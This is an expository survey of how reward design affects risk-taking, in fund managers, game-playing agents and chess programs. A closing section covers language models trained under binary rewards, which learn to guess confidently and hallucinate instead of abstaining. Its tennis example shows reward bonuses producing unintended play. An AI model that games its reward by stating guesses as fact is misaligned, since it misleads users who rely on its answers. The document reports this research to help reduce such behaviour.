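Half a year of monthly returns gives a poor estimate of volatility. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of an estimate from six monthly returns is about 32% of the true volatility. With 125 daily returns, which cover about the same period, it is about 6%.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, therefore repeated the test with daily returns from 230 US funds. When Busse combined the daily returns into monthly ones, trailing managers again seemed to raise their risk more than leading managers, but the difference disappeared in the daily returns themselves. Busse traced the false result to autocorrelation, meaning that one day's return is related to the next. If gains tend to follow gains, for example, they build up over a month, and monthly returns look more volatile than the daily ones would suggest.

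Goriaev and colleagues found a different fault, in how researchers had judged statistical significance. The standard test calculates

*Q* = 16*N*(*f* − 0.25)²,

where *N* is the number of funds and *f* is the share that trailed and then had an above-median ratio. A result is significant at the 5% level if *Q* is above 3.84. With 334 funds in one year, a share of 27.7% would be enough. But the formula assumes that each fund's luck is independent of the others', and many funds belong to the same few companies. If 334 funds gave only as much information as 50 independent ones, the share would have to reach 31.9%.

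Goriaev and colleagues applied the usual test to 811 US growth funds from 1976 to 1994. The results supported the tournament hypothesis in every year from 1987 to 1991 and contradicted it in four other years. The researchers then simulated 10,000 sets of returns in which no manager responded to mid-year rank but funds' returns were correlated with one another as in the real data. Against these simulations, only the 1991 result was significant, and one year in 19 is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. This removes much of the original evidence, but it doesn't show that managers ignored their rank. Because the funds' returns were correlated, the data contain so little independent information that the test could easily miss a modest effect.

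*Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2012) identified a further problem, called sorting bias. *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) summarizes the problem: sorting funds by return may also sort them by risk. Suppose two funds normally have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of a year, one happens to have 18% and the other 12%. If the market rises, the riskier fund will probably lead. If both return to 15% in the second half, the trailing fund's volatility will have risen by a quarter and the leader's will have fallen by a sixth, although neither manager was responding to the rankings.

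After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that trailing managers raised their risk in the second half of the year, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first half. This is the best remaining evidence for the original hypothesis.

A fund's volatility can also change without any trading. A stock usually becomes more volatile after its price falls, partly because the company's debts are then larger relative to the value of its shares. A trailing manager who keeps the same stocks may therefore appear to be taking more risk on purpose. In US data for 1991 to 2010, even index funds, which hold the stocks in a published index, tended to have larger rises in volatility after a weak first half. Among actively managed funds, changes in the volatility of the stocks already held explained about two-thirds of the differences in how much fund volatility changed. Managers' trades in the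 second half had no detectable link with their mid-year rank. Their trades in the first half did, but a fall of a tenth of the rankings added only 0.05 percentage points to monthly volatility in the second half.

The incentive may also have weakened. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, low performers took more risk toward the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. It also reports that managers shifted risk less when the flow-performance relation was less convex. Both findings fit the idea that managers respond to the shape of the reward, though much else in the fund industry changed over the same period.

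### When leaders have reason to take more risk

Some models predict the opposite of Brown and colleagues' tournament hypothesis. In Taylor's 2003 model, two managers each choose between a risky investment and a safe one. The leader stays ahead if both make the same choice, so the trailing manager needs to choose differently, and each tries to be unpredictable. According to Chen and colleagues, the model predicts that leaders take more market risk than trailing managers.

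Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, reach a similar conclusion for a large number of managers. Each manager divides a fund between one stock and one bond with the same average return. New money depends on how far the fund finishes above or below the industry average, and each further point above the average attracts more money than the last. Because this reward is convex, a manager does best by finishing as far from the average as possible, in either direction.

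To see why the leaders choose the stock, suppose that by mid-year the average fund has grown from $100 to $110, a leading fund has reached $120 and a trailing fund is still at $100. Half of the industry's money is in the stock, so if the stock then rises or falls by 10%, the average fund gains or loses $5.50.

| Fund at mid-year | Change in gap from the average if it holds the stock | If it holds the bond |
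|---|---|---|
| Leading, $120 | $6.50 | $5.50 |
| Trailing, $100 | $4.50 | $5.50 |

The leader has more money to put at risk, so holding the stock moves the leader further from the average than holding the bond does. The trailing manager gets further from the average by staying out of the stock.

The prediction reverses because the reward keeps growing with the margin. Under a win-only reward, a leader has a lead to protect and gains nothing by extending it. In Basak and Makarov's model, a leader gains more from extending the lead than it would lose if the lead shrank by the same amount. The model bans short sales (bets that a price will fall), but without that ban leaders still take more risk than trailing managers as long as the convexity of the reward outweighs the managers' dislike of risk. When dislike of risk dominates, leaders may take the same risk as trailing managers or less.

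Basak and Makarov argue that researchers have been too quick to count greater risk-taking by leading managers as evidence against a tournament. Busse, for example, found that leaders, if anything, raised their risk slightly more than trailing managers. The argument is sound, but it makes the tournament hypothesis harder to test. If a tournament can lead either group to take more risk, knowing only which group did so can't show whether managers care about the rankings.

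### Leaders who protect a large lead

Chen and colleagues model three or more managers competing for a reward that only one can win, with a limit on how much risk they can take. In their model, trailing managers take as much risk as they can, and the leader cuts risk to zero only if the lead is large enough.

A leader who is barely ahead of one rival wins about half the time by taking no further risk. With two rivals, the leader wins only about a quarter of the time this way, because both rivals have to fall short. Taking as much risk as they do raises the leader's chance to about a third, so the leader should keep taking risk. But if the lead over both rivals is one standard deviation of the result each can still add, and results are normally distributed, the leader wins 71% of the time by playing safe and 63% by matching their risk.

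Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on daily returns from 1999 to 2022, covering 58,419 fund-years (a fund-year is one fund in one year). They classed funds in the top fifth of their category at mid-year as leaders and those in the bottom fifth as trailers. On average, leaders reduced their yearly volatility by 0.421 percentage points compared with funds in the middle. Trailers reduced theirs by 0.337 points, which neither the model nor the tournament hypothesis predicts. These changes are small compared with the average fund's volatility of 20%.

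Nearly all of the leaders' reduction in volatility came from those furthest ahead. At mid-year, funds in the top 5% cut their volatility by about 1.9 points, while those between the 80th and 95th percentiles hardly changed theirs. The leaders' average reduction also grew during the year, reaching 0.821 points for December. That fits the model well, because a lead is safer when rivals have less time to catch up.

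Chen and colleagues calculate that a fund ten percentage points further ahead would cut its volatility by 6.31 points more. Leads were usually much smaller. The median leader was 1.53 points above the cutoff for the top fifth, and only one leader in twenty was more than 3.35 points above it. By the same estimate, a fund with a 3.35-point lead would cut its volatility by about 1.1 points more than the median leader.

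Mean reversion could explain part of the pattern. Funds that happen to take unusually high risk often end up near the top or bottom of the rankings, and their risk then falls back to normal, so both leaders and trailers would seem to become cautious. Chen and colleagues reply that the size of the gap mattered much more for leaders than for trailers, which suggests a deliberate choice by at least some leaders. They also reinterpret Brown and colleagues' result as leaders becoming more cautious rather than trailers becoming bolder.

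### What extra risk cost investors

Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, studied how investors fared when managers changed their funds' risk for any reason, using a sample of 2,335 US stock funds between 1980 and 2006. For each fund, they calculated how volatile its current holdings would have been over the previous 36 months and subtracted the fund's actual volatility over the same period. Because both figures cover the same months, a general rise in market volatility can't be mistaken for a manager's decision.

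The table compares funds whose volatility rose by more than 2.5 percentage points on this measure with funds whose volatility changed by less than one point. A fund's abnormal return is what it earned beyond what one would expect from its exposure to the market and to small, cheap and recently rising stocks. The rankings are also based on abnormal return, over the following year.

| | Top tenth | Middle | Bottom tenth | Abnormal return per year |
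|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable risk | 8.7% | 84.2% | 7.1% | −0.7% |
| Raised risk | 15.2% | 67.1% | 17.7% | −2.6% |

Fund managers who raised risk were more likely to finish in the top tenth, but their average returns were lower, by about $190 a year on a $10,000 investment. This is reckless from the standpoint of investors, who want good returns for the risk they take.

Raising risk could still benefit the manager. Compared with keeping risk stable, it added 6.5 percentage points to the chance of a top finish and took 17.1 points from the chance of a middling one. Raising risk is worthwhile if a middling finish is worth less than 0.38 (6.5/17.1) of a top one. The hypothetical manager valued it at 0.37, so raising risk would be slightly better.

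These figures don't prove that the extra risk caused the poor returns, because weak managers may be more likely to change their risk. Huang and colleagues looked for a motive by comparing funds with more to gain from new money to funds with less. Among funds with above-median fees, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, compared with 10.5% of funds with lower fees. The high-fee funds that did this had an abnormal return of −2.9% a year, and the low-fee funds that did had one of −1.2%. High-fee funds as a whole did only slightly worse than low-fee ones, and the gap was smaller than the difference in fees, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The same pattern appeared in young funds, small funds and funds from small companies, whose inflows are also more sensitive to performance.

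The poor returns came mostly from managers who concentrated their funds in fewer stocks or industries. Managers who raised their risk by holding less cash or by choosing stocks that react more strongly to the market lost much less in returns. Concentrated bets are also better for climbing the rankings, because rivals don't share them. But Huang and colleagues did not sort funds by mid-year rank, so their results show how costly extra risk was but not whether trailing managers took more of it.

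### How fear of dismissal restrains trailing managers

Managers with poor results are more likely to lose their jobs. Suppose the risk of dismissal after a bottom finish costs the hypothetical manager a further 20% of pay on average. The three outcomes are then worth +22%, 0 and −33%, and the value of a middling finish rises from 0.37 to 33/55, or 0.6. Since 0.6 is well above 0.38, the manager would now turn down the trade in Huang and colleagues' data.

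Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, tested whether the balance between pay and job security affects how much risk managers take. When the stock market rises, investors put more money into funds, top managers earn larger bonuses, and dismissed managers can find new jobs more easily. When it falls, even the best funds attract little money, and fund companies close funds and dismiss managers. Trailing managers should therefore take more risk than leaders in rising markets and less in falling ones.

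Kempf and colleagues found both patterns in 18,924 yearly observations of US funds from 1980 to 2003. The difference between trailing and leading managers was larger when the market moved further in either direction. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, a study of British funds, likewise reports that in falling markets the mid-year winners among a company's funds raised their risk above that of the losers, and attributes this to the losers' concern for their jobs.

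The sorting bias could produce a similar contrast between rising and falling markets. In a rising market, funds with unusually high risk tend to lead, and when their risk returns to normal, the trailing managers look bold by comparison. In a falling market those funds trail, so trailing managers look cautious. Kempf and colleagues used the funds' holdings to measure the risk that managers intended to take, which is better than relying on returns alone. But after removing the bias, Schwarz found that trailing managers' behavior did not depend on the market. The two results are hard to reconcile, so this contrast is weaker evidence for fear of dismissal than it first appears.

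Fear of dismissal could also explain why trailing managers in Chen and colleagues' data reduced risk. Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it, and later in the year the reductions were too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence suggests that agents facing a real penalty for coming last don't reliably gamble when they are behind, even when the prizes at the top are large. It is uncertain how much of that restraint comes from the penalty, because many of the measured changes in risk are small and some would have happened without any decision by the manager.

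A penalty can also stop deterring an agent that no longer expects to avoid it. Kempf and colleagues discuss managers who have done so badly by mid-year that dismissal seems almost certain. Such managers might "gamble for resurrection", because another bad result could hardly make their current jobs less secure. But it could still ruin their chances of finding another job, which is a reason for caution. In Chen and colleagues' data, the trailing managers who were furthest behind reduced their risk the most, so gambling does not seem to have been the usual response.

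## What game-playing agents learn when ties and losses are scored differently

A reward determines which policy is best, but training doesn't always find that policy. McMillen and Veloso calculated their robots' best plays from known probabilities. A learning agent has to learn the odds by playing, and what it tries next depends on what has happened so far. It may therefore miss a gamble that a win-only reward favors. It may also become cautious for reasons unrelated to the value of a tie.

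### Learning to choose between a tie and a gamble

Suppose an agent again chooses between a certain tie, worth *d*, and a gamble that wins with probability *p*, and that it gambles with probability *q*. A policy-gradient algorithm, a standard way to train such agents, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In the simplest version, a single number θ determines how likely the agent is to gamble, with *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With a learning rate α, which sets the size of each adjustment, θ changes after each game as follows.

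| What happened | How often | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gambled and won | *qp* | +α(1 − *q*) |
| The agent gambled and lost | *q*(1 − *p*) | 0 |
| The agent took the tie | 1 − *q* | −α*dq* |

Multiplying each change by its frequency and adding the results gives the average update:

α × *q*(1 − *q*) × (*p* − *d*).

The first two factors are never negative, so the direction depends only on whether *p* is greater than *d*, which also determines the better choice. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and α = 1, a tie value of 0.5 changes θ by an average of −0.075 per game, toward the tie. A tie value of 0 changes it by an average of +0.05, toward the gamble.

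Rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss also place a tie halfway between a loss and a win, and they produce an average update in the same direction as rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 but twice as large. A game that earns a reward of 0 changes nothing, so the agent becomes more cautious after ties with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and after losses with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Agents trained with these two sets of rewards can therefore behave differently after a short period of training, even though they have the same best policy.

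### Why a learner may never find the gamble

Under a win-only reward, the simple learner changes only when it wins. If it starts by gambling in half its games, and the gamble wins once in 1,000 tries, it will average one win per 2,000 games. There is a 61% chance that it wins none of its first 1,000 games and so learns nothing from them. The gamble earns more reward on average than the tie, but the agent has no evidence of that until it wins.

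An agent that starts out cautious has a similar problem even when the gamble is reasonable. If it gambles in only 1% of games, *q*(1 − *q*) is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, and so is the average update. With *p* = 0.2, the agent would see one win in every 500 games.

Self-play can produce rewards that give an agent no information about which moves are better. *GameSmith* describes this in tic-tac-toe, where two competent players always draw, so every match has the same reward. Methods that train language models by comparing a group of answers to the same question stall in the same way when every answer gets the same reward. In *GameSmith*'s own computer-generated games, 3% to 15% of self-play matches ended in draws throughout training. But the selection process had excluded games that random players always drew, as well as games in which fewer than a quarter of matches between two reference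 programs had a winner. The low draw rate therefore doesn't show that self-play would avoid the problem in other games.

A second obstacle affects learners that stop trying an option after a few bad results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The learner keeps choosing options it overrates, which corrects those estimates, but it stops trying options it underrates, so those estimates stay too low. Niv and colleagues (2002) found a similar bias in simulated bees, which learned to prefer flowers with a steady amount of nectar to flowers with a variable amount but the same average.

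The effect can be large. Suppose a tie is worth half a win and a gamble wins with probability *p* = 60%, so gambling is the better choice. A learner starts by gambling and continues as long as it has won at least half its gambles. Four in ten learners lose the first gamble and give up at once. The chance that losses outnumber wins at some point is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or two-thirds, so most learners settle for the tie. If the gamble wins only 40% of the time, every learner eventually makes the correct choice and abandons it, so learners err only by being too cautious.

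This protection disappears when a tie is worth nothing. Losses can't bring the gamble's average reward below 0, the reward for a tie, so they give the learner no reason to prefer the tie. After the first win, the gamble's average stays above the tie's. A win-only agent may still fail to learn to gamble on a long shot because wins are rare, but the hot stove effect can't keep it from learning to gamble when the alternative is a certain tie.

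A learner rewarded only for wins can still settle on a cautious option if that option sometimes wins. In the last step of McMillen and Veloso's robot soccer, a tied team wins 25% of the time with the offensive play and 5% with the balanced one. A learner has a 42% chance of not winning in its first three tries with the offensive play, which leaves that play's average reward at zero. If it then switches to the balanced play and wins, the balanced play's average stays above zero, and a learner that always picks the option with the higher average never returns to the offensive play. Occasionally choosing at random prevents this, which is one reason training algorithms usually include some random exploration.

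### Extra penalties in a wargame

Adding a penalty for losing makes a safe outcome more valuable by comparison. In *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project, Wang and Soatto tested such penalties in a simplified version of a wargame by the research organization RAND. An attacker and a defender move at the same time for 20 turns, spending limited resources without seeing everything the opponent does. Each agent first trained for 150 million steps against a program with fixed rules and then against saved earlier versions of its opponent.

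Under the game's own scoring, the agents improved steadily over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto measured this in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. The attacker rose from below 300 to nearly 1600, and the defender from about 1000 to nearly 2000.

Wang and Soatto then tried two additions to the reward, one that penalized bad outcomes more heavily and one that penalized each action. In both cases the agents became passive and more games ran out of time. In several runs, both sides learned to protect the score they had instead of trying to win. According to Wang and Soatto, the game already rewards hedging, so the additions rewarded caution a second time.

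The direction fits the theory, particularly for the heavier penalty. Penalizing actions discourages them more directly, whatever a tie is worth. But Wang and Soatto would compare styles of play only once later generations reliably beat earlier ones, and the agents with the added terms never met that standard. An earlier version of the training method had also collapsed partway through, so some of the passivity may come from unstable training. The project shows that penalties can stop agents from learning to compete, but not how a well-trained agent would play under them.

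### Why a tennis agent preferred lobs

A tennis point can't be tied, so the scoring of ties can't explain why an agent plays defensively in tennis. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, trained an agent in a simulation where it chooses a type of shot and the result is drawn from a table of probabilities. The agent won 98.2% of 500 matches against an opponent rated as its equal. It blocked about 94–95% of serves instead of hitting a more ambitious return, and 60–63% of its rally shots were defensive lobs. Mohan estimates that professionals block roughly 20–30% of serves and hit defensive lobs on 5–15% of rally shots.

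The published numbers don't support Mohan's main explanation for this style, that the reward punished lost points more than it rewarded won ones. The agent received 1 for winning a point, plus various bonuses, and −1 for losing one, or −0.8 if it lost with an attacking shot. An earlier version deducted 5 for a lost point, and agents trained on it blocked 87% of returns. Mohan then cut the penalty and added bonuses for attacking, yet the final agent blocked more often. Other parts of the simulation also changed during development, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but a heavy penalty was clearly not necessary for defensive play.

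The shot probabilities and a small bonus for keeping the ball in play are a better explanation. The agent received 0.05 each time a rally continued after its shot. The table shows a new calculation of what an agent would earn by repeating one type of shot until the point ended. The calculation uses Mohan's basic probabilities and leaves out fatigue and the bonuses for long rallies and important points.

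| Shot | Chance of winning the point | Reward for the result | Rally bonus | Attacking bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 54.5% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neutral shot | 56.3% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Aggressive shot | 51.6% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Both safer shots win more points than the aggressive one, so an agent rewarded only for winning the point would also have reason to play cautiously, but it would choose the neutral shot. With the bonuses, the lob earns the most reward because it keeps the rally going longest and collects the most bonuses along the way. The bonus for winning a long rally also favors the lob. Adding bonuses during the rally seems harmless and is intended to give the agent more frequent feedback, but it is enough to change which shot is best.

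### Agents with a set taste for risk

*Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) changes how much weight agents give to good and bad surprises, rather than changing the rewards. A surprise is the difference between what the agent expected and what it got. The algorithm multiplies good surprises by a risk level τ and bad ones by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the two count equally, as in ordinary training. At τ = 0.1 a bad surprise counts nine times as much as a good one of the same size.

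A test showed that the τ setting works. An agent had to reach a flag on a 4 × 4 grid without stepping in water, while wind pushed it in a random direction half the time. Agents with τ from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest route, well away from the water. Those with τ at 0.8 and 0.9 took the shortest route, along the water's edge. At 0.1, the agent was so cautious that it didn't always reach the flag.

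For the choice between a tie and a gamble, the method values the gamble at

τ*p* / [τ*p* + (1 − τ)(1 − *p*)],

and the agent should take the gamble when this is more than *d*. The table gives the chance of winning that the gamble needs.

| Risk level | Win-only (*d* = 0) | *d* = 1/4 | *d* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (τ = 0.1) | Above 0 | 75% | 90% |
| Neutral (τ = 0.5) | Above 0 | 25% | 50% |
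| Bold (τ = 0.9) | Above 0 | 3.6% | 10% |

The setting has a large effect when a tie is worth something and no effect when a tie is worth nothing. A win-only reward gives nothing for a tie, so a designer can't use the setting to repair it. A risk-averse utility function fails to help for the same reason.

The middle column applies to SumoAnts, one of two games that Jiang and colleagues used for competitive tests. Two simulated four-legged robots try to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. The reward is 2,000 for a win, −1,000 for a draw and −2,000 for a loss, so *d* = 1/4. Agents also receive smaller rewards during training to help them learn to move.

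Jiang and colleagues trained one agent at each of nine risk levels and had every pair play 200 games. The more cautious the agent, the better it did. Cautious agents spread their legs, lowered their bodies and held their ground, while bold ones kept attacking. In a separate group, the agents' risk levels could change during training. One agent from this group won 97% of its games against the boldest agent and 73% against the neutral one, but only 50% against the most cautious.

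A high-variance strategy doesn't always win most often. When attacking mostly creates openings for the opponent, an agent that cares only about winning should defend. The experiment doesn't show the effect of a win-only reward, because all the agents trained with a draw worth a quarter of a win. In the group with changing risk levels, weak agents copied strong ones, and the ratings used to identify the strong ones counted a draw as half a win. That group settled at risk levels between 0.2 and 0.4, but both the training reward and the ratings gave its members credit for draws.

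The other game, Slimevolley, is a simplified form of volleyball in which an agent scores 1 when its opponent loses a life and −1 when it loses one itself. No risk level was best. The agent at 0.4 won 97% of its games against the agent at 0.2, but the agent at 0.6 was about even with both. Jiang and colleagues call this a cycle, although in a true cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, each agent would beat the next. There was only one agent at each level, so luck in training could also explain some of the pattern. For example, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent at 0.2 had got stuck with a weakness that the agent at 0.4 happened to exploit.

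An agent's style of play can reflect poor skill as well as incentives. Pasqualini and colleagues' Go program, Leela Zero Score, lost games by chasing a larger margin, which may have reflected both. A convincing test of how the value of a tie affects play would change only that value.

### Changing the value of a draw in chess programs

There appears to be no published experiment that trains the same game-playing agent twice and changes only the value of a tie. The studies of the wargame, the tennis agent and the risk levels are therefore indirect evidence. The available tests on chess programs come closer to such an experiment, but each one either changes too little or changes something else as well.

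The closest experiment that retrained an agent from scratch is *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), which trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess. In one variant, a player wins by forcing a stalemate, where the opponent is to move and is not in check but has no legal move. In standard chess, stalemate is a draw.

Under the new rule, stalemates accounted for 37.2% of decisive games, though this overstates their importance, because AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could have given checkmate. The variant was one of the four most decisive, but White's average score rose only from 51.8% to 53.0% in fast games and from 50.8% to 51.1% in slower ones. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who studied the games, found little change in the opening and middlegame and concluded that a defender can almost always hold a draw without relying on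 stalemate.

The change affected only stalemates, which became worth a full point to one player and nothing to the other. All other draws kept their value. The players' scores still added up to 1, so the game stayed zero-sum. A win-only reward would make every draw worth nothing to both players, which could change their play from the first move.

Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, tested a penalty for a more common kind of draw. A game is normally drawn when the same position occurs three times. Under Qi's rule, White loses if it causes the repetition, while Black can still use repetition to draw. Qi had the chess program Stockfish play against itself from 100 standard openings under both rules. The new rule led to fewer draws and more wins for both White and Black, even when White was the weaker player. Qi attributes this to White having to look for active moves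 instead of settling for a draw, which led to complications that sometimes worked out in White's favor.

Qi produced this behavior by removing any White move that would have repeated a position for the third time, so Stockfish did not learn it or account for the risk of losing. The change also gave the program no incentive to avoid other draws or to plan around the rule earlier in the game. Qi also began retraining a neural network under the new rule, but neither that network nor the standard one had fully converged.

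Some programs can change how they value a draw without retraining. Chess programmers call this setting "contempt", because a program should avoid draws against an opponent it is expected to beat. Three of Qi's tests with a weaker White differed only in White's contempt, which was set to avoid draws, treat them neutrally or favor them. The results were qualitatively similar. This fairly direct comparison suggests that contempt mattered less than the difference in strength, but it covers only one kind of mismatch.

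*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) describes a program that searches through possible continuations and can sometimes prove that a move leads to a draw. It plays that move if it estimates its prospects to be below a threshold. Wins count as 1, draws as 0 and losses as −1, so in theory the threshold should be 0, the value of a draw. In 1,000-game tests on the seed-sowing board game awari, a threshold near 0 worked best for two versions of the program, raising their scores by 3.6–6.3% compared with a version that never took a proven draw for its own sake. A program that valued draws no more than losses would behave like that weaker version. The threshold affected only the final choice of move in positions with a proven draw, not how the program searched or learned.

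A program can draw less often without valuing draws less. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, left the scoring alone and changed what a chess program assumes about its opponent. The program examines its own moves as usual, but it stops refining its prediction of the opponent's reply after a set number of looks at the opponent's options. The lower that number, the weaker the opponent it prepares for. Joshi played 100 self-play games at each setting. With ordinary search, most games were draws. With a limit of about five looks, decisive games were roughly as common as draws, and with a limit of one, they were more than 2.5 times as common as draws. The program chose moves that work well against weak opponents but may be objectively bad, which looks much like the recklessness that a low tie value would produce.

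This kind of gamble can help a player who is already losing. Joshi also tested the method in games where the program started without its queen against a fixed opponent. Searching 800 positions per move, the program won 57.8% of these games with the method and 35.3% with ordinary search.

In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), language models played chess against Stockfish, reviewed their games and revised a set of saved programs and notes for the next round. A draw counted as half a win, but a game that reached the move limit counted as a loss, so a model in a level position had a reason to secure a draw before the limit. On games it had not reviewed, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised its score from 37.5% at the start to an average of 73.3% over the last five of 20 rounds. But Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test with a different rule for unfinished games, so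 the improvement doesn't show whether the rule affected how the model treated draws.

The board game Diplomacy would suit a direct test, because organizers already score its draws in different ways. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Suppose a game ends in a draw with three survivors holding 17, 16 and 1 centers. One common system gives each survivor a third of a win. Another divides the win in proportion to the squares of their holdings, or about 0.53, 0.47 and 0.002. Under the second system, the leader should give up the draw only if its chance of winning outright is better than 53%, while the smallest survivor would sacrifice almost nothing by trying to win. Agents trained under the two systems should therefore differ most when they are close to elimination. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison. It is also unclear whether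 anyone has trained robot soccer teams under both chess scoring and a win-only reward to see whether they learn the plays that McMillen and Veloso's method recommends.

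## Language models when "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer

A language model that is unsure of a fact can guess or abstain by saying "I don't know". Abstaining is the safe outcome, like a certain draw, and guessing is the gamble. Guessing is better when its chance of success is above *d*, the value of the safe outcome. A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so *d* is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

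Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this incentive helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. The errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

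Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, so hallucinations are avoidable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, stresses. But developers compare models largely by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which abstaining can't raise. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

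Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how much credit an abstention would earn, and the scoring followed that rule, the remedy improved every model's score. The experiment shows how a scoring rule can affect a developer's choice of methods, but testing how a reward changes the model itself requires training models on different rewards.

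### How group scoring treats an abstention

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

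Suppose a group contains two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The table compares a binary reward with a ternary reward, which scores abstentions separately. (The binary reward here uses 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which makes no difference to the advantages.)

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.60 |
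| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |

The binary reward doesn't distinguish the abstention from the errors, but it still makes abstaining less common relative to answering, because only attempts ever succeed. Under the binary reward, the seven attempts have an average advantage of +0.08 and the abstention has −0.58. Under the ternary reward, the attempts average −0.06 and the abstention gets +0.44.

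If a group of responses contains only errors and abstentions, a binary reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. A ternary reward scores the abstentions higher than the errors.

### What happened when only the reward changed

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same language models with the binary and ternary rewards in the table above, changing only the value of the safe outcome. Research on chess programs lacks a comparable experiment. The training questions came from a benchmark called CRAG, and the tests used CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The results below are averages over the four tests for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, when it had no documents to consult.

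| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training with the binary reward eliminated abstention. Compared with the untrained model, it raised correct answers by 4.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 10.2 points. The ternary reward led to about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than the binary reward, but also fewer correct ones.

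The ternary model gave up 5.7 points of correct answers for 48.5 points of abstentions, a worthwhile trade if an abstention is worth more than about 0.12 of a correct answer. When the models could consult documents, the threshold was about 0.21. By this standard, the binary model is reckless unless its designer places almost no value on abstaining when it doesn't know the answer.

On CRAG, with documents available, abstention also became more common each time the reward for it rose. Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model with three different rewards for abstaining, and their binary run adds a fourth.

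| Reward for abstaining | *d* | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first step up from a binary reward lowered correct answers by 2.6 points and wrong answers by 12.6 points, so most of the abstentions replaced errors. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the standard ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

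Larger models also improved with the ternary reward. On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they fell from 28.6% to 21.0% on average over the four tests, with almost no change in correct answers. But Wei and colleagues compared each of these models only with the same model before this training, so the results don't measure how much harm a binary reward would do at that size.

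Having only two reward levels doesn't cause the guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a response a reward of 0 if it contradicted documents from the web and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earned the full reward. Training cut an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on short factual questions from 60.6% to 27.6%. This reward sets *d* at 1, so a model that maximized only that would never risk an answer. Training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior, which helped to keep it answering.

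### Making wrong answers cost more

A designer can also leave abstentions at 0 and deduct a penalty *L* for each wrong answer. Like a penalty for losing a game, this sets *d* at *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 10, the model should answer only when it is more than about 91% likely to be right.

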